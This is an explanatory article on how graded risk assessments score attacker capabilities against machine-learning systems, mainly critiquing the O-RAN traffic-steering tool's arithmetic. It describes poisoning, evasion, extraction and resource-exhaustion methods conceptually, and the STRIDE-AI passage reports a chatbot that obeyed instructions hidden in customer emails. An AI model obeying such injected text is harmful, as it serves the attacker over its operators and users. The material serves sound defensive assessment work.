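# Scoring attacker capabilities on graded scales in risk assessments of machine-learning systems

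## What a graded risk assessment of a machine-learning system does

A graded risk assessment estimates how exposed a machine-learning system is to attack. An assessor answers a fixed list of questions about the system by choosing verbal grades such as "Easy" or "Hard". A program turns the grades into numbers and combines them into a risk score for each kind of attack. The attacks belong to adversarial machine learning, which means they exploit how a model learns or decides, for example by feeding it doctored examples until it learns something false. Breaking into the server on which a model runs is a matter for ordinary computer security.

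Two schemes describe the procedure in enough detail to follow from the first answer to the final number. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) presents a scheme for mobile networks that follow the O-RAN architecture, in which equipment from different vendors connects through open interfaces and machine learning manages much of the traffic. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents one for machine-learning systems of any kind. Both schemes come largely from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and share an author, Asaf Shabtai.

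### From one answer to a ranked list

Both questionnaires include a question about how easily the threat actor can compromise the training data. In FRAME, the assessor picks one of five grades, from Very Easy to Very Hard. In their own version, Habler and colleagues graded the task Very Easy for a traffic-steering system, which decides which cell of a mobile network should serve each phone. Their threat actor controlled one or more malicious phones. The system learns from records that the network has collected from phones and cells, and anyone can buy a phone and make it send false signals.

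The tool converts the grade Very Easy to a capability score of 1, the highest on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines that score with the scores for everything else a particular attack requires to get a likelihood score, which is 0.79 for one kind of attack on the training data. Multiplying the likelihood score by ratings of the attack's harm and effectiveness gives a risk score, here 7.90 out of 10. The tool scores the other attacks the same way and sorts them by risk. This attack ranks highest, so the operator should look at it first.

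The vocabulary comes from *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from a scheme for assessing security risk in company networks. A threat actor is the person, group or state behind an attack. An attacker capability is something the threat actor must have for the attack to work, an attack technique is the method, and the impact is the resulting damage.

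Both schemes specify a threat actor before the questions begin, because the answers depend on who is attacking. In O-RAN, according to Habler and colleagues, a phone can distort its own signals and observe which cell the network assigns to it. A company that supplies the software layer on which the network's applications run could reach the training data and the model itself. Habler and colleagues count suppliers as threat actors partly because an outsider may get in by compromising a supplier's product, even if the supplier is not malicious.

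### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of images of stop signs altered so that a vision system classifies them as speed-limit signs.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The traffic-steering model retrains continually on what phones report, so an attacker can corrupt the next version by sending manipulated signals from their own phones. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated computer-worm signatures, and 2008, against spam filters.

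Other attackers want information. One of the systems on which Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME scores product reviews on a shopping platform and shows the best-scored reviews first. An attacker could carry out model extraction by submitting carefully varied reviews, noting where each appears in the list, and training a copy of the scoring model on the results. Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

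Resource exhaustion, which Vassilev and colleagues list as an energy-latency attack, makes the model slow or expensive to run. In one version, the attacker searches for inputs that increase activity in every layer of a neural network at once, so the hardware can't use the shortcuts that normally save work. On the shopping platform, a few such reviews could delay the display of everyone else's.

Security specialists group the damage into three types: integrity (the system gives wrong answers), availability (it stops working properly) and privacy (it leaks information about its data or its design). The assessor grades impacts separately from capabilities, and the impact grades depend on what the system is for. For traffic steering, Habler and colleagues rated wrong answers on a few attacker-chosen inputs as Medium, because only the users tied to those inputs would get better or worse service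 than they should. They rated wrong answers on every input as Very High and theft of a copy of the model as Very Low, though a company whose business depends on its model would probably rate that theft higher.

### White-box and black-box attacks

An attacker can pursue the same goal with very different means, and evasion is the clearest example. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can use them to calculate the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each small change in the input. The attacker can then change the input in the direction that increases the error.

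A black-box attacker cannot see a model's internals but can send it many inputs and learn from the outputs. Habler and colleagues demonstrated this on the part of the traffic-steering system that classifies a phone's signal as excellent, good, average or poor. They used an existing technique named HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's classifications. It starts from one poor signal and one excellent signal, searches between them for the point where the classification changes, and adjusts the input along that boundary. The demonstration used a fixed dataset from a simulator because no live version of the application was available, so it shows a weakness in the classifier more than a successful attack on a working network.

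Another way is to train a substitute model on similar data, use white-box methods to craft an input that deceives the substitute, and then use that input on the real target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes. Habler and colleagues call such attacks "complete black-box", which they define as requiring no access to the model, yet they list limited query access among the requirements. The label describes how the attacker prepares, but the attacker still needs some way to get the input to the model.

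Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since they use interfaces that are open for normal use. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and researchers study them mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary. Grey-box attacks fall in between, with the attacker having only partial knowledge. A risk assessment has to weigh these differences, because white-box attacks tend to work better but require more of the attacker.

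### Access and knowledge

To record what each attack asks for, Habler and colleagues divide capabilities into access and knowledge. Access is what the attacker can reach, alter or query. Knowledge is information that helps in designing the attack. Each kind concerns either the data or the model:

| | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Training dataset; features and the functions that compute them; raw data; sensor data; labels; a surrogate dataset that resembles the real one | Queries that return confidence scores; queries that return only the decision |
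| **Knowledge** | The training data; which features are in use; which raw data are in use; statistical properties of the data | The exact model; the algorithm and its hyperparameters; the algorithm alone; the task alone |

An attacker with training-data access can access the processed dataset from which the model learns, and therefore knows the exact samples and features. Decision-only query access is far weaker, because the attacker can submit an input but sees only the final classification, not the model's confidence. Hyperparameter knowledge covers the learning algorithm and the settings its designers chose, such as a neural network's architecture or learning rate. An attacker with task knowledge knows only what goes into the model and what comes out, for example that it predicts a phone's quality of service from the current state of the cells.

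Some of these capabilities include others. An attacker who knows the exact model also knows what task it performs, and one who sees confidence scores can work out the decision. Such pairs are clearly ranked, and the included capability can never be harder to obtain. In other pairs, neither capability includes the other. An intruder who copies the training dataset may not know which algorithm the developers ran on it, and someone who downloads a published model may never see the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker of the second kind, who has the model and its parameters but lacks the training data. Neither access to the dataset nor access to the model is stronger for every purpose.

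Mathematicians call such an arrangement a partial order, and Habler and colleagues describe their capabilities as partially ordered. Scoring the capabilities makes every pair comparable. Once training-data access and model knowledge each have a score between 0 and 1, either one is higher or they tie, and the program can offset a little less of one with a little more of the other. An assessor may have good reason to think that the data are easier to get at than the model in a particular system, but that reason has to come from facts about the system, because the definitions of the capabilities don't supply it.

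### Three kinds of scale

Whether such trades make sense depends on what kind of number a capability score is. The standard vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing the information they record.

Race placings form an ordinal scale. They show who beat whom, but not by how much. The organisers could replace 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 5 and 40 without changing the order. Comparing runners or picking out the one in the middle would give the same result with either set of labels, but the average placing would depend on which labels the organisers chose.

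Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as the step from 15 to 20. Adding a constant to every reading or changing the size of the unit preserves averages, and converting to Fahrenheit does both. The average of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is 15, or 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and averaging the two Fahrenheit readings, 50 and 68, also gives 59. The conversion does not preserve ratios. Although 20 is twice 10, 68 is not twice 50, because zero on either scale is only a convention.

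Weight in kilograms is on a ratio scale, where zero means no weight. A four-kilogram object is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one, and the ratio is the same in pounds because it describes the objects themselves. One can add, average, multiply and divide values on this scale.

The rule behind the classification is that researchers should use only statistics that remain valid when they switch from one legitimate version of a scale to another, as Stevens wanted. For example, *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record length.

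The grades in a risk questionnaire seem to give only an order, like placings in a race. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval*, notes that we do not know whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" in a survey equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". Nor do we know whether the step from Very Easy to Easy equals the step from Easy to Medium. Yet Habler and colleagues average their capability scores and Shapira and colleagues multiply theirs, and both operations use more than the order of the grades.

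Stevens wrote that averaging ordinal data was improper, but he was less strict than his reputation: he said it often led to fruitful results and saw little use in outlawing it. Such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject the whole classification as a guide to practice. For risk scores, it is enough to recognize that if replacing one set of numbers with an equally defensible set changes a ranking of attacks, the ranking depends partly on the choice of numbers.

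### Why organisations want one number

Despite these doubts, a single score per attack lets an organisation rank attacks when deciding which defences to pay for. The organisation could instead use the grades without combining them, but that would leave a long list to compare. The O-RAN tool covers 16 attack techniques and more than twenty questions, and an attack that is easy to mount may do little harm, while a devastating one may need an insider. Shapira and colleagues intend their scores for system owners who know their own system well but have no training in adversarial machine learning.

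Other tools assess only part of this risk. Bitton and colleagues point out that software for testing a model's robustness measures how well an attack works against that model but doesn't account for where the model is deployed or what the attacker would need. Conventional network security tools can show that an intruder can alter a file on some machine, but not that the file holds training data or that altering it would change the model's decisions elsewhere.

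Ideally, an organisation would have a record of how often each attack happens. A motor insurer can count past accidents and estimate the cost of future ones. To do the same for poisoning, a mobile operator would need to know how many attackers had tried it against comparable systems, how many had succeeded and what the damage had cost. Organisations often have no such figures, and neither scheme uses them. Both draw on published research for how well each technique works, but the researchers had already decided to launch the attack, so their results do not show how often anyone else will try. In place of frequencies, both schemes use the graded answers about capabilities, on the assumption that easier attacks are more likely. This is plausible, although an easy attack may never happen if nobody gains from it.

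It is unclear what the final score means. In the traffic-steering example, white-box poisoning scored 7.90 and white-box evasion 7.29. The gap might reflect a real difference in danger, or it might come from how someone chose the number that stands for "Easy".

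## The O-RAN method: how "Easy" becomes 0.8

The O-RAN scheme began as a threat analysis without scores. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis in Open Radio Access Networks* (Bitton, Avraham and colleagues, 2022) set out who might attack machine learning in such a network, what each attacker could reach, and which attacks that access would allow. A March 2023 revision, with Habler as first author, added an eight-step risk assessment and a tool that does the arithmetic. A peer-reviewed version followed in 2025. The 2023 revision applies all eight steps to the traffic-steering system and shows the tool's inputs as well as its results, so readers can check most of the scores by hand.

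### Choosing the attacker and grading the harm

The assessor describes the use case, then selects a deployment scenario and a threat actor. The five scenarios differ in which parts of the network train the model and which run it. Habler and colleagues chose the second, in which a slower controller trains the model and a faster one runs it. For the threat actor, they chose malicious phones ("user equipment" in industry terms). Neither choice enters the calculation as a number, so they affect the result only if the assessor keeps them in mind when answering the questions.

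Next the assessor grades the impact of seven threats. The tool turns each grade into a number out of 10:

| Threat | Grade | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs for inputs the attacker selects | Medium | 6 |
| Wrong outputs for every input | Very High | 10 |
| Revealing whether a record was in the training data | Low | 4 |
| Revealing general properties of the training data | Medium | 6 |
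| Exposing the training records themselves | Medium | 6 |
| Extracting a copy of the model | Very Low | 2 |
| Making the model use more resources | High | 8 |

The assessor has to justify each grade in a sentence or two. Wrong outputs for every input are graded Very High, for instance, because they would set off a flood of anomaly alerts and make the network keep moving phones between cells, which uses up its capacity. The numbers assigned to the grades have no such justification. They rise in equal steps of two, so the worst outcome counts as exactly five times as bad as the theft of the model.

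### Answering the capability questions

The fourth step is the longest. The assessor answers questions about the data, the model and the way users interact with it, and the tool gives each answer a capability score. A higher score means a stronger attacker. For traffic steering and malicious phones, the grades and scores were:

| Question | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How easily can an attacker compromise the sensor or raw data behind the training set? | Easy | 0.8 |
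| How easily can an attacker compromise the training data? | Very Easy | 1 |
| How easily can an attacker get samples of the training data, or similar data? | Easy | 0.8 |
| How easily can an attacker manipulate the model's features? | Medium | 0.6 |
| How easily can an attacker compromise the labelling? | Very Hard | 0.2 |
| How easily can an attacker compromise the sensor or raw data used for predictions? | Easy | 0.8 |
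| How much data validation does the defender perform? | Basic | 0.4 |
| How much manual feature engineering is there? | Extensive | 0.5 |
| Does the model build on a public model or a common architecture? | Publicly available pretrained model | 1 |
| How often does the operator retrain the model? | Always | 1 |
| Does retraining start from scratch? | From scratch | 1 |
| How complex is the model relative to the amount of training data? | Low complexity | 0.4 |
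| Does the operator evaluate the model while it is in use? | Yes, but without A/B testing | 0.8 |
| How does an attacker trigger the attack? | Remotely | 1 |
| What feedback do users get from the model? | Decision only | 0.6 |
| What can an attacker know about the data? | Raw data | 0.8 |
| What can an attacker know about the model? | The model | 1 |

Habler and colleagues use the first question, Q1, as their example. The raw data include signal information from phones and cells, and they grade the task Easy because an attacker can send false signals from their own phones. They add that falsifying a cell's reports is much harder, because the attacker would first have to compromise the cell. The single grade therefore covers two data sources of very different difficulty and reflects the easier one. Whether an attacker must first compromise a cell also depends on who runs it. In *Rogue Cell*,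 Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) examine an attack on traffic steering in a network that several operators share, where a cell may itself be hostile.

The 2023 revision gives no reason for setting "Easy" at 0.8, or for any other value. It refers to a predefined scale for each question, so the mapping can differ from one question to the next, but it doesn't print the scales. The questions that begin "How easily" appear to share one scale, in which Very Easy is 1, Easy is 0.8, Medium is 0.6 and Very Hard is 0.2. That leaves 0.4 for Hard, a grade that no answer received. The remaining questions have their own lists of answers, and "Extensive" feature engineering gets a 0.5, which doesn't fit the steps of 0.2.

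Very Hard is worth 0.2, so an attacker still gets some credit for a capability that is very hard to obtain, however essential it is to the attack. This would be reasonable on a scale of effort, since attackers do sometimes manage very hard things, but it matters more once the tool starts averaging scores.

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the rule that a higher score means a stronger attacker. Basic data validation sounds like a weak defence, which should help the attacker, but it scores only 0.4. Low model complexity also scores 0.4, even though such models, according to the comment beside it, tend to overfit and are more vulnerable to poisoning. According to the comment on evaluation, a production system would probably use A/B testing (trying a new version on some users and comparing it with the old one), but the chosen grade is "Yes, but without A/B testing".

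The two grades for data manipulation also conflict. Manipulating the signals a phone sends is graded Easy (0.8), while compromising the training set is graded Very Easy (1). But a phone can reach the training set only by sending signals that the network records, so the second task includes the first and can't be easier.

### Matching attacks to capabilities

Habler and colleagues did the fifth step once for all use cases, so it needs no input from the assessor. For each of the 16 attack techniques, they recorded which threats it can cause and which capabilities it requires. A requirement of 1 means the attacker must have the capability, 0 means the attack doesn't need it, and values in between are possible.

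They also gave every technique an effectiveness score based on results in earlier research: 1 for Highly Effective, 0.8 for Effective, 0.5 for Somewhat Effective and 0.3 for Low Effectiveness. White-box evasion got 1, and evasion that relies only on the model's decisions got 0.5. The drop from Effective to Somewhat Effective is larger than the other two drops, so the numbers may reflect a judgement about how far apart the grades are, but the revision does not describe one.

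The sixth step combines everything with two formulas:

> likelihood = average of (requirement × capability score)
>
> risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood

The average includes only the capabilities the attack requires. An attack that can lead to several threats gets a separate risk score for each, calculated with that threat's impact score.

For example, the mapping lists nine relevant entries for white-box evasion, but the tool merges two pairs. It combines manipulating raw data (0.8) and manipulating features (0.6) at prediction time into one entry with the higher score, and knowledge of the model and access to it into one entry with a score of 1. That leaves seven scores: 0.4 for data validation, 0.5 for feature engineering, 0.8 for manipulating prediction data, 1 for the model, 1 for triggering the attack, 0.6 for feedback and 0.8 for knowledge of the data. Their average is 5.1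 / 7 = 0.729, which is the likelihood in the tool. Multiplying it by an effectiveness of 1 and an impact of 10 gives 7.29. Without the merging, which the formulas don't mention, the average would have been 0.744.

A partial requirement makes an attack look less likely than a full requirement would. For example, evasion through a substitute model trained on similar data has a requirement of 0.5 for feedback from the target. The tool halves the feedback score, from 0.6 to 0.3, but still counts it as a full entry in the average, so the likelihood is 4.6 / 7, or 0.657. The likelihood would be 0.700 if the attack fully required feedback and 0.717 if it required none. Dividing by the sum of the requirements instead of the number of entries would remove the problem and give 0.708.

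Six of the 16 attacks have a likelihood of zero, which no average of positive scores can produce. For each of them, the mapping contains a requirement of 2, outside the stated range of 0 to 1. Four of these attacks need the model's confidence scores, but an attacker using a phone sees only the model's decisions. The other two need the training data, but such an attacker knows only what kind of raw data the network collects. The 2 seems to work as a veto that sets the likelihood to zero if the attacker's score for that capability is below 1. Neither formula includes this rule, though it removes more than a third of the attacks from consideration.

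These are the remaining ten, each with the most harmful threat it can bring about:

| Attack | Likelihood | Effectiveness | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box poisoning | 0.790 | 1 | 10 | 7.90 |
| White-box evasion | 0.729 | 1 | 10 | 7.29 |
| White-box resource exhaustion | 0.688 | 1 | 8 | 5.50 |
| Evasion through a substitute model | 0.657 | 0.8 | 10 | 5.26 |
| White-box reconstruction of training data | 0.783 | 1 | 6 | 4.70 |
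| Resource exhaustion through a substitute model | 0.688 | 0.8 | 8 | 4.40 |
| Evasion using only decisions | 0.729 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.64 |
| White-box membership inference | 0.780 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.50 |
| Membership inference using only decisions | 0.717 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Model extraction using only decisions | 0.688 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.41 |

The highest likelihood is only 1.2 times the lowest, while the impact scores differ by a factor of five and the effectiveness scores by a factor of more than three. Most of the questionnaire is about capabilities, but once an attack has passed the veto, those answers have little effect on its rank. They decide the order only when impact and effectiveness are equal or nearly equal, as they are for the top two attacks.

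### Recomputing the top score

The last multiplication behind the top score is simple: an effectiveness of 1, times an impact of 10, times a likelihood of 0.790, is 7.90. The 0.790 is harder to reproduce. After merging, white-box poisoning appears to have ten requirements:

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Data validation | 0.4 |
| Manipulating the training data | 1 |
| Samples of similar data | 0.8 |
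| Knowledge of and access to the model | 1 |
| Frequent retraining | 1 |
| Retraining from scratch | 1 |
| Model complexity | 0.4 |
| Online evaluation | 0.8 |
| Triggering the attack | 1 |
| Knowledge of the data | 0.8 |

These add up to 8.2, for an average of 0.82 and a risk score of 8.20. A likelihood of 0.790 would need a total of 7.9. Counting feature engineering (0.5) instead of samples of similar data (0.8) would give that total. This substitution would make some sense, because an attacker who has the real model has no obvious need for similar data to train a substitute. But this is a guess about one entry, and the same procedure reproduces the other nine likelihoods without adjustment. White-box poisoning ranks first with either total.

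Several of the ten requirements describe the system rather than the attacker: how often the operator retrains, whether retraining starts from scratch and how complex the model is. They affect how well poisoning would work, but each has the same weight in the average as knowledge of the model. Retraining and starting from scratch both score 1, which raises the likelihood of poisoning without making the phone's owner any more capable.

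### Whether a phone could carry out the attack

White-box poisoning is demanding because the attacker has to find the training records that will do the most damage once the model has learned from them. The attacker must work out what model a given set of records would produce, then change the records to increase that model's errors, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another. In the 2022 threat analysis, Bitton and colleagues require the attacker to know the exact model and have access to the processed training set.

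The threat analysis assumes much weaker capabilities for phones. A phone's owner knows the model's task and the kind of raw data it uses, controls the phone's own signals, and sees the model's decisions. The analysis therefore puts white-box poisoning, white-box evasion, and white-box resource exhaustion out of a phone's reach, but the tool ranks these three attacks highest for phones.

Habler and colleagues attribute the 7.90 to the threat actor's access to the model, the actor's ability to poison it, and the high impact. They have a good case that the actor can poison the model, since the network retrains on what phones report and doesn't check the reports for adversarial manipulation.

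The case for access to the model is much weaker. When the questionnaire asks whether the model builds on a public one, the written answer starts with "No", then adds that O-RAN is open, so it may be possible to download the models from the repository, and that an attacker could also train a substitute. The grade is nevertheless "Publicly available pretrained model", with the full score of 1. An open architecture doesn't imply that an operator publishes its trained models. Even if an attacker obtained a copy, the constant retraining that raises the score for poisoning would soon make it out of date. An attacker who uses a substitute model is carrying out a black-box attack, which has its own row in the tool.

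The generous answer about the model only partly explains why white-box poisoning ranks first, because the attack would stay there without it. If the assessor followed the threat analysis and scored the phone's knowledge of and access to the model as 0, the reported total of 7.9 would drop to 6.9, giving white-box poisoning a likelihood of 6.9 / 10 and a risk score of 6.90. White-box evasion would fall further, to 5.86, because it has fewer requirements and so each zero lowers its average more.

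Suppose the attacker can't alter the training data either. White-box poisoning would drop to 5.90 but still rank first, just ahead of white-box evasion. The method would assign 59% of the maximum likelihood to an attack that consists of using knowledge of the model to alter its training data, even though the attacker has neither the knowledge nor the access. Averaging produces this result because eight easier or less relevant requirements make up for the two essential ones. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest would give zero.

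The tool's veto would also have given zero if it had applied here. Black-box poisoning that uses the training data has a requirement of 2 for knowledge of the data. Phones score 0.8 on that knowledge, so the tool rules the attack out. White-box poisoning has a requirement of 1 for the same knowledge and keeps its likelihood of 0.790. By the tool's scores, phones can't carry out poisoning with a substitute model but are most dangerous when they attempt the version that also needs the real model.

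Something similar happens with evasion. Habler and colleagues demonstrated a black-box attack, which uses only the model's decisions, with a malicious phone as the assumed attacker. The mapping gives this attack the same requirements as white-box evasion, including knowledge of the model and access to it. Both attacks therefore have a likelihood of 0.729, but the black-box attack is less effective, so its risk score is lower, at 3.64. Its likelihood score doesn't reflect how much easier it is to attack without needing the model's internals, which is the main reason to use a black-box attack.

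The type of model is another problem for the two highest scores. Both are for attacks that follow gradients, but the demonstration targeted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the questionnaire describes the current model as a decision tree. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. An attacker would need a method built for trees, a substitute model of another type, or a technique like the one in the demonstration. The tool includes no question about whether gradient attacks work on the model.

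A doubtful impact score also helps put white-box evasion in second place. In describing the mapping, Habler and colleagues list the attack's effect as wrong outputs for specific inputs, which has an impact score of 6. The tool also lists wrong outputs for every input, which scores 10, although changing one phone's signal doesn't change how the model treats other phones. With an impact score of 6, white-box evasion would score 4.37 overall and fall behind five other attacks.

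### Acting on the ranking

In the seventh step the tool sorts the attacks, and in the eighth the operator picks defences against those at the top. For white-box poisoning, Habler and colleagues suggest removing suspicious training records, reducing noise in the data, or adding a second model that detects poisoned samples. In one study they cite, removing suspicious records made a model 10% more robust but reduced its accuracy by 1–3% and made training take five times as long, which is a serious drawback for a system that retrains continually.

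An operator who paid for data cleaning, filtering and anomaly detection would see little change in the score. All three come under the question on data validation, which is one of ten entries in the average and already scores only 0.4. If a perfect defence brought that to 0, the risk score for white-box poisoning would fall from 7.90 to 7.50, and the attack would still be at the top of the list.

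## Defining the grades and choosing their numbers

When an assessor grades a capability Easy and a tool converts that grade to 0.8, the score depends on how Easy was defined and, separately, on how its number was chosen. The number can be arbitrary even when the grade is clearly defined, and deriving it carefully doesn't help if two assessors mean different things by Easy.

### Labels and anchors

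An anchor is a written description of what must be true for a grade to apply. A grade without an anchor, such as Hard, is a bare label. Habler and colleagues did not publish anchors for their grades, which run from Very Easy to Very Hard, so a reader who disagrees with one of their answers can't tell whether the disagreement is about the network or about what the grade means.

Product certification has much more detailed anchors. Laboratories that certify smartcards, firewalls and similar products under an international standard follow a common evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022). They estimate the attack potential that someone would need to break the product by adding up points for five factors. These are the main grades:

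| Factor | Grades and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to three months 10; over six months 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

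More points mean a harder attack, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to a capability score. For example, an attack might take up to a month (4 points) and require a proficient attacker (3), restricted documents (3), easy access to the product (1) and standard equipment (0). The total of 11 points falls in the Enhanced-Basic band. The Moderate band starts at 14 points and the High band at 20.

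The anchors refer to facts that an assessor can look up. Knowledge is graded restricted if the developer shares it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams inside the developer have it, and critical if only a few individuals do. An assessor could grade knowledge of the traffic-steering model in the same way, by finding out who holds the model file and on what terms.

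The anchors carry over to other products more easily than the points do. GlobalPlatform (2026), a standards body for secure chips and devices, compares the general manual with the smartcard version. "Multiple experts" is worth 8 points in the general manual. In the smartcard version, it is worth 7 points for working out an attack and 6 for carrying out one that has already been worked out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adds a factor for access to samples of the product.

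Grade descriptions for machine-learning attacks are usually less detailed. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) multiplies a likelihood grade from 1 to 5 by an impact grade from 1 to 5, but it describes only likelihood grades 1 and 5, so the assessor has to work out what 2, 3 and 4 mean. A 1 is for attacks that take significant resources and have no public tools, such as tampering with a model's weights. A 5 is for attacks that almost anyone can run with automated tools, such as typing malicious instructions into a chatbot.

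In their case study, they tested a chatbot that read customer emails and found that the model would obey instructions an attacker hid in an email. They graded the likelihood 4 and the impact 5, for a score of 20. After they cleaned the incoming text and marked it as separate from the system's own instructions, the success rate across five kinds of attack fell from 80% to 15%, and they lowered the likelihood to 2. But the likelihood grades are defined by tools and expertise, and the same people still had access to the same tools. The new grade seems to reflect how often the attack works, which isn't among the scale's criteria.

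The cut-off for the top category is also unclear. In the text, scores of 20 or more are Critical, but in the caption of the scoring matrix, only scores above 20 are. The only possible score above 20 is 25, so under the caption's rule a system would need a 5 on both scales to count as Critical, and the chatbot's score of 20 would not qualify.

### Anchoring grades in a code repository

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) defines 62 security controls, each scored from 0 to 3. For limits on how many requests a user can send, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to behaviour. For each of the 15 controls that a public repository can show, the paper also lists the files that count as evidence. The assessor scores these controls from those files in a fixed, dated snapshot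 of the project, and gives a 0 if the evidence is missing.

A program then works out how feasible each attack technique is, using the techniques and defences listed in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some controls are mandatory for a defence and others are alternatives. The defence gets the grade of its weakest mandatory control or its best alternative, whichever is lower. If any core defence against a technique is absent, the technique gets the highest feasibility level, 3. It gets 0 only if all the core defences have full strength and the optional ones score at least 2. These rules use only the order of the grades, so nobody has to decide how far apart 1 and 2 are. Huang and colleagues state that feasibility is not a probability.

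They tried this on five open-source projects and 54 techniques. Twenty-five techniques came out at the highest level for vLLM, a program for running language models, and all 54 did for a small demonstration project with no evidence of any of the 15 controls. They then added an automatic inventory of software components and a stricter automatic code scan to a copy of vLLM. One technique dropped from level 1 to level 0, and anyone can trace the change to the files that caused it.

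Scoring missing evidence as 0 makes an assessment repeatable, but it gives an undocumented control the same score as an absent one. A company may limit requests at a gateway that does not appear in its public code. Huang and colleagues accept that their results may therefore overstate feasibility.

The anchors also don't determine which controls are mandatory. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all 54 techniques came out at the highest level in all five projects, and improving eight of the controls changed nothing. They describe the mapping from controls to defences as a governance choice and publish it with a version number so that others can repeat the assessment or dispute it.

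### What a grade has to fix

A grade must specify an actor, an asset, a budget and a date to be checkable. For the O-RAN question about the data behind the training set, an anchor for Easy could read: "As of December 2026, the owner of up to ten ordinary phones, with no help from the operator's staff, could alter at least 1% of the records in the next training run within a month and for less than €5,000." The figures are illustrative, but an assessor who doubts one of them knows what to test.

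The grade depends on the actor, because the same task may be trivial for a supplier and out of reach for a customer. It should cover only what the actor can do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, defines capability as resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity, and treats intent and targeting as separate characteristics. An assessor who answers Hard because nobody would bother is grading intent instead of capability. If the scheme has a separate question about motive, doubts about motive then lower the score twice.

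Naming the asset would have split the O-RAN grade into one for phones' signals and one for cells' reports. A budget is just as necessary, because many attacks on models become possible if the attacker can send enough queries. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker with the right access can keep trying, so their feasibility levels don't distinguish an attack that takes a hundred queries from one that takes ten million.

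### How grades expire

Grades need a date because the difficulty of an attack changes over time. Suppose an assessor grades a break-in Very Hard because it takes a team of experts several weeks. If an AI system can later do the same work cheaply and without human help, the grade is out of date, even though the network hasn't changed.

A less dramatic event, such as the release of a public tool, can also make a grade wrong. The lowest likelihood grade in *STRIDE-AI*, for example, applies only while no such tool exists. The smartcard points allow for this by separating the discovery of an attack from its use, since the first attacker may need months and several experts, while later ones may need only a set of instructions.

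Defenders' updates also make grades out of date. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard to update, whereas connected devices get regular patches, so a grade for a connected device may not last as long. The 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers information systems in general, lets an organisation reassess only the factors that have changed since the initial assessment, including what attackers are capable of. This requires a record of the reason for each grade, because an assessor who finds only the word "Hard" can't tell whether the reason still holds.

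### Equal spacing

The simplest way to get numbers is to divide the scale into equal steps, as the O-RAN tool does with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In *Modeling Attacker “Danger” Based on Classification and Cyber-Physical System Security*, Umanskiy, Korol and colleagues do much the same for attacks on industrial control systems. Their levels are Critical (1), High (0.75), Medium (0.5), Low (0.25) and Very Low (0.001).

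Because the grades are evenly spaced, the number of grades and the end points determine each grade's value. Medium is worth 0.6 in the O-RAN tool and 0.5 here only because one scale starts at 0.2 and the other starts almost at zero. Adding a sixth grade and spacing the grades evenly again would change most of the old values, even though the attackers were the same.

Umanskiy and colleagues use the same five values for different things. An attacker graded High has a 75% chance of carrying out a given threat. State-sponsored attackers get 0.75 for resources, and cyberterrorists get 1. For the time an attack takes, 1 means within a day, 0.75 within a week, 0.5 within a month and 0.25 within a year.

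Time has a natural unit, so we can check whether equal steps suit it. If the values for a day and a year stay fixed and the score falls by the same amount for every extra day, a week scores 0.99 and a month 0.94. If the score instead falls by the same amount each time the duration doubles, a week scores 0.75 and a month 0.57, close to the values in the paper. Equal steps are therefore reasonable for these time grades if doublings matter more than days, but that can't be determined from the grades alone. Resources and motivation have no natural unit, so they can't be checked this way.

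Letting assessors choose any number doesn't solve the problem. Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, score how well an organisation has put each defence in place. They suggest three values but accept anything from 0 to 1, so an assessor can enter 0.65 without knowing what distinguishes it from 0.6. They also recommend varying each score to see how much the overall result changes. The organisation can then see which scores need careful work, though not what the right values are.

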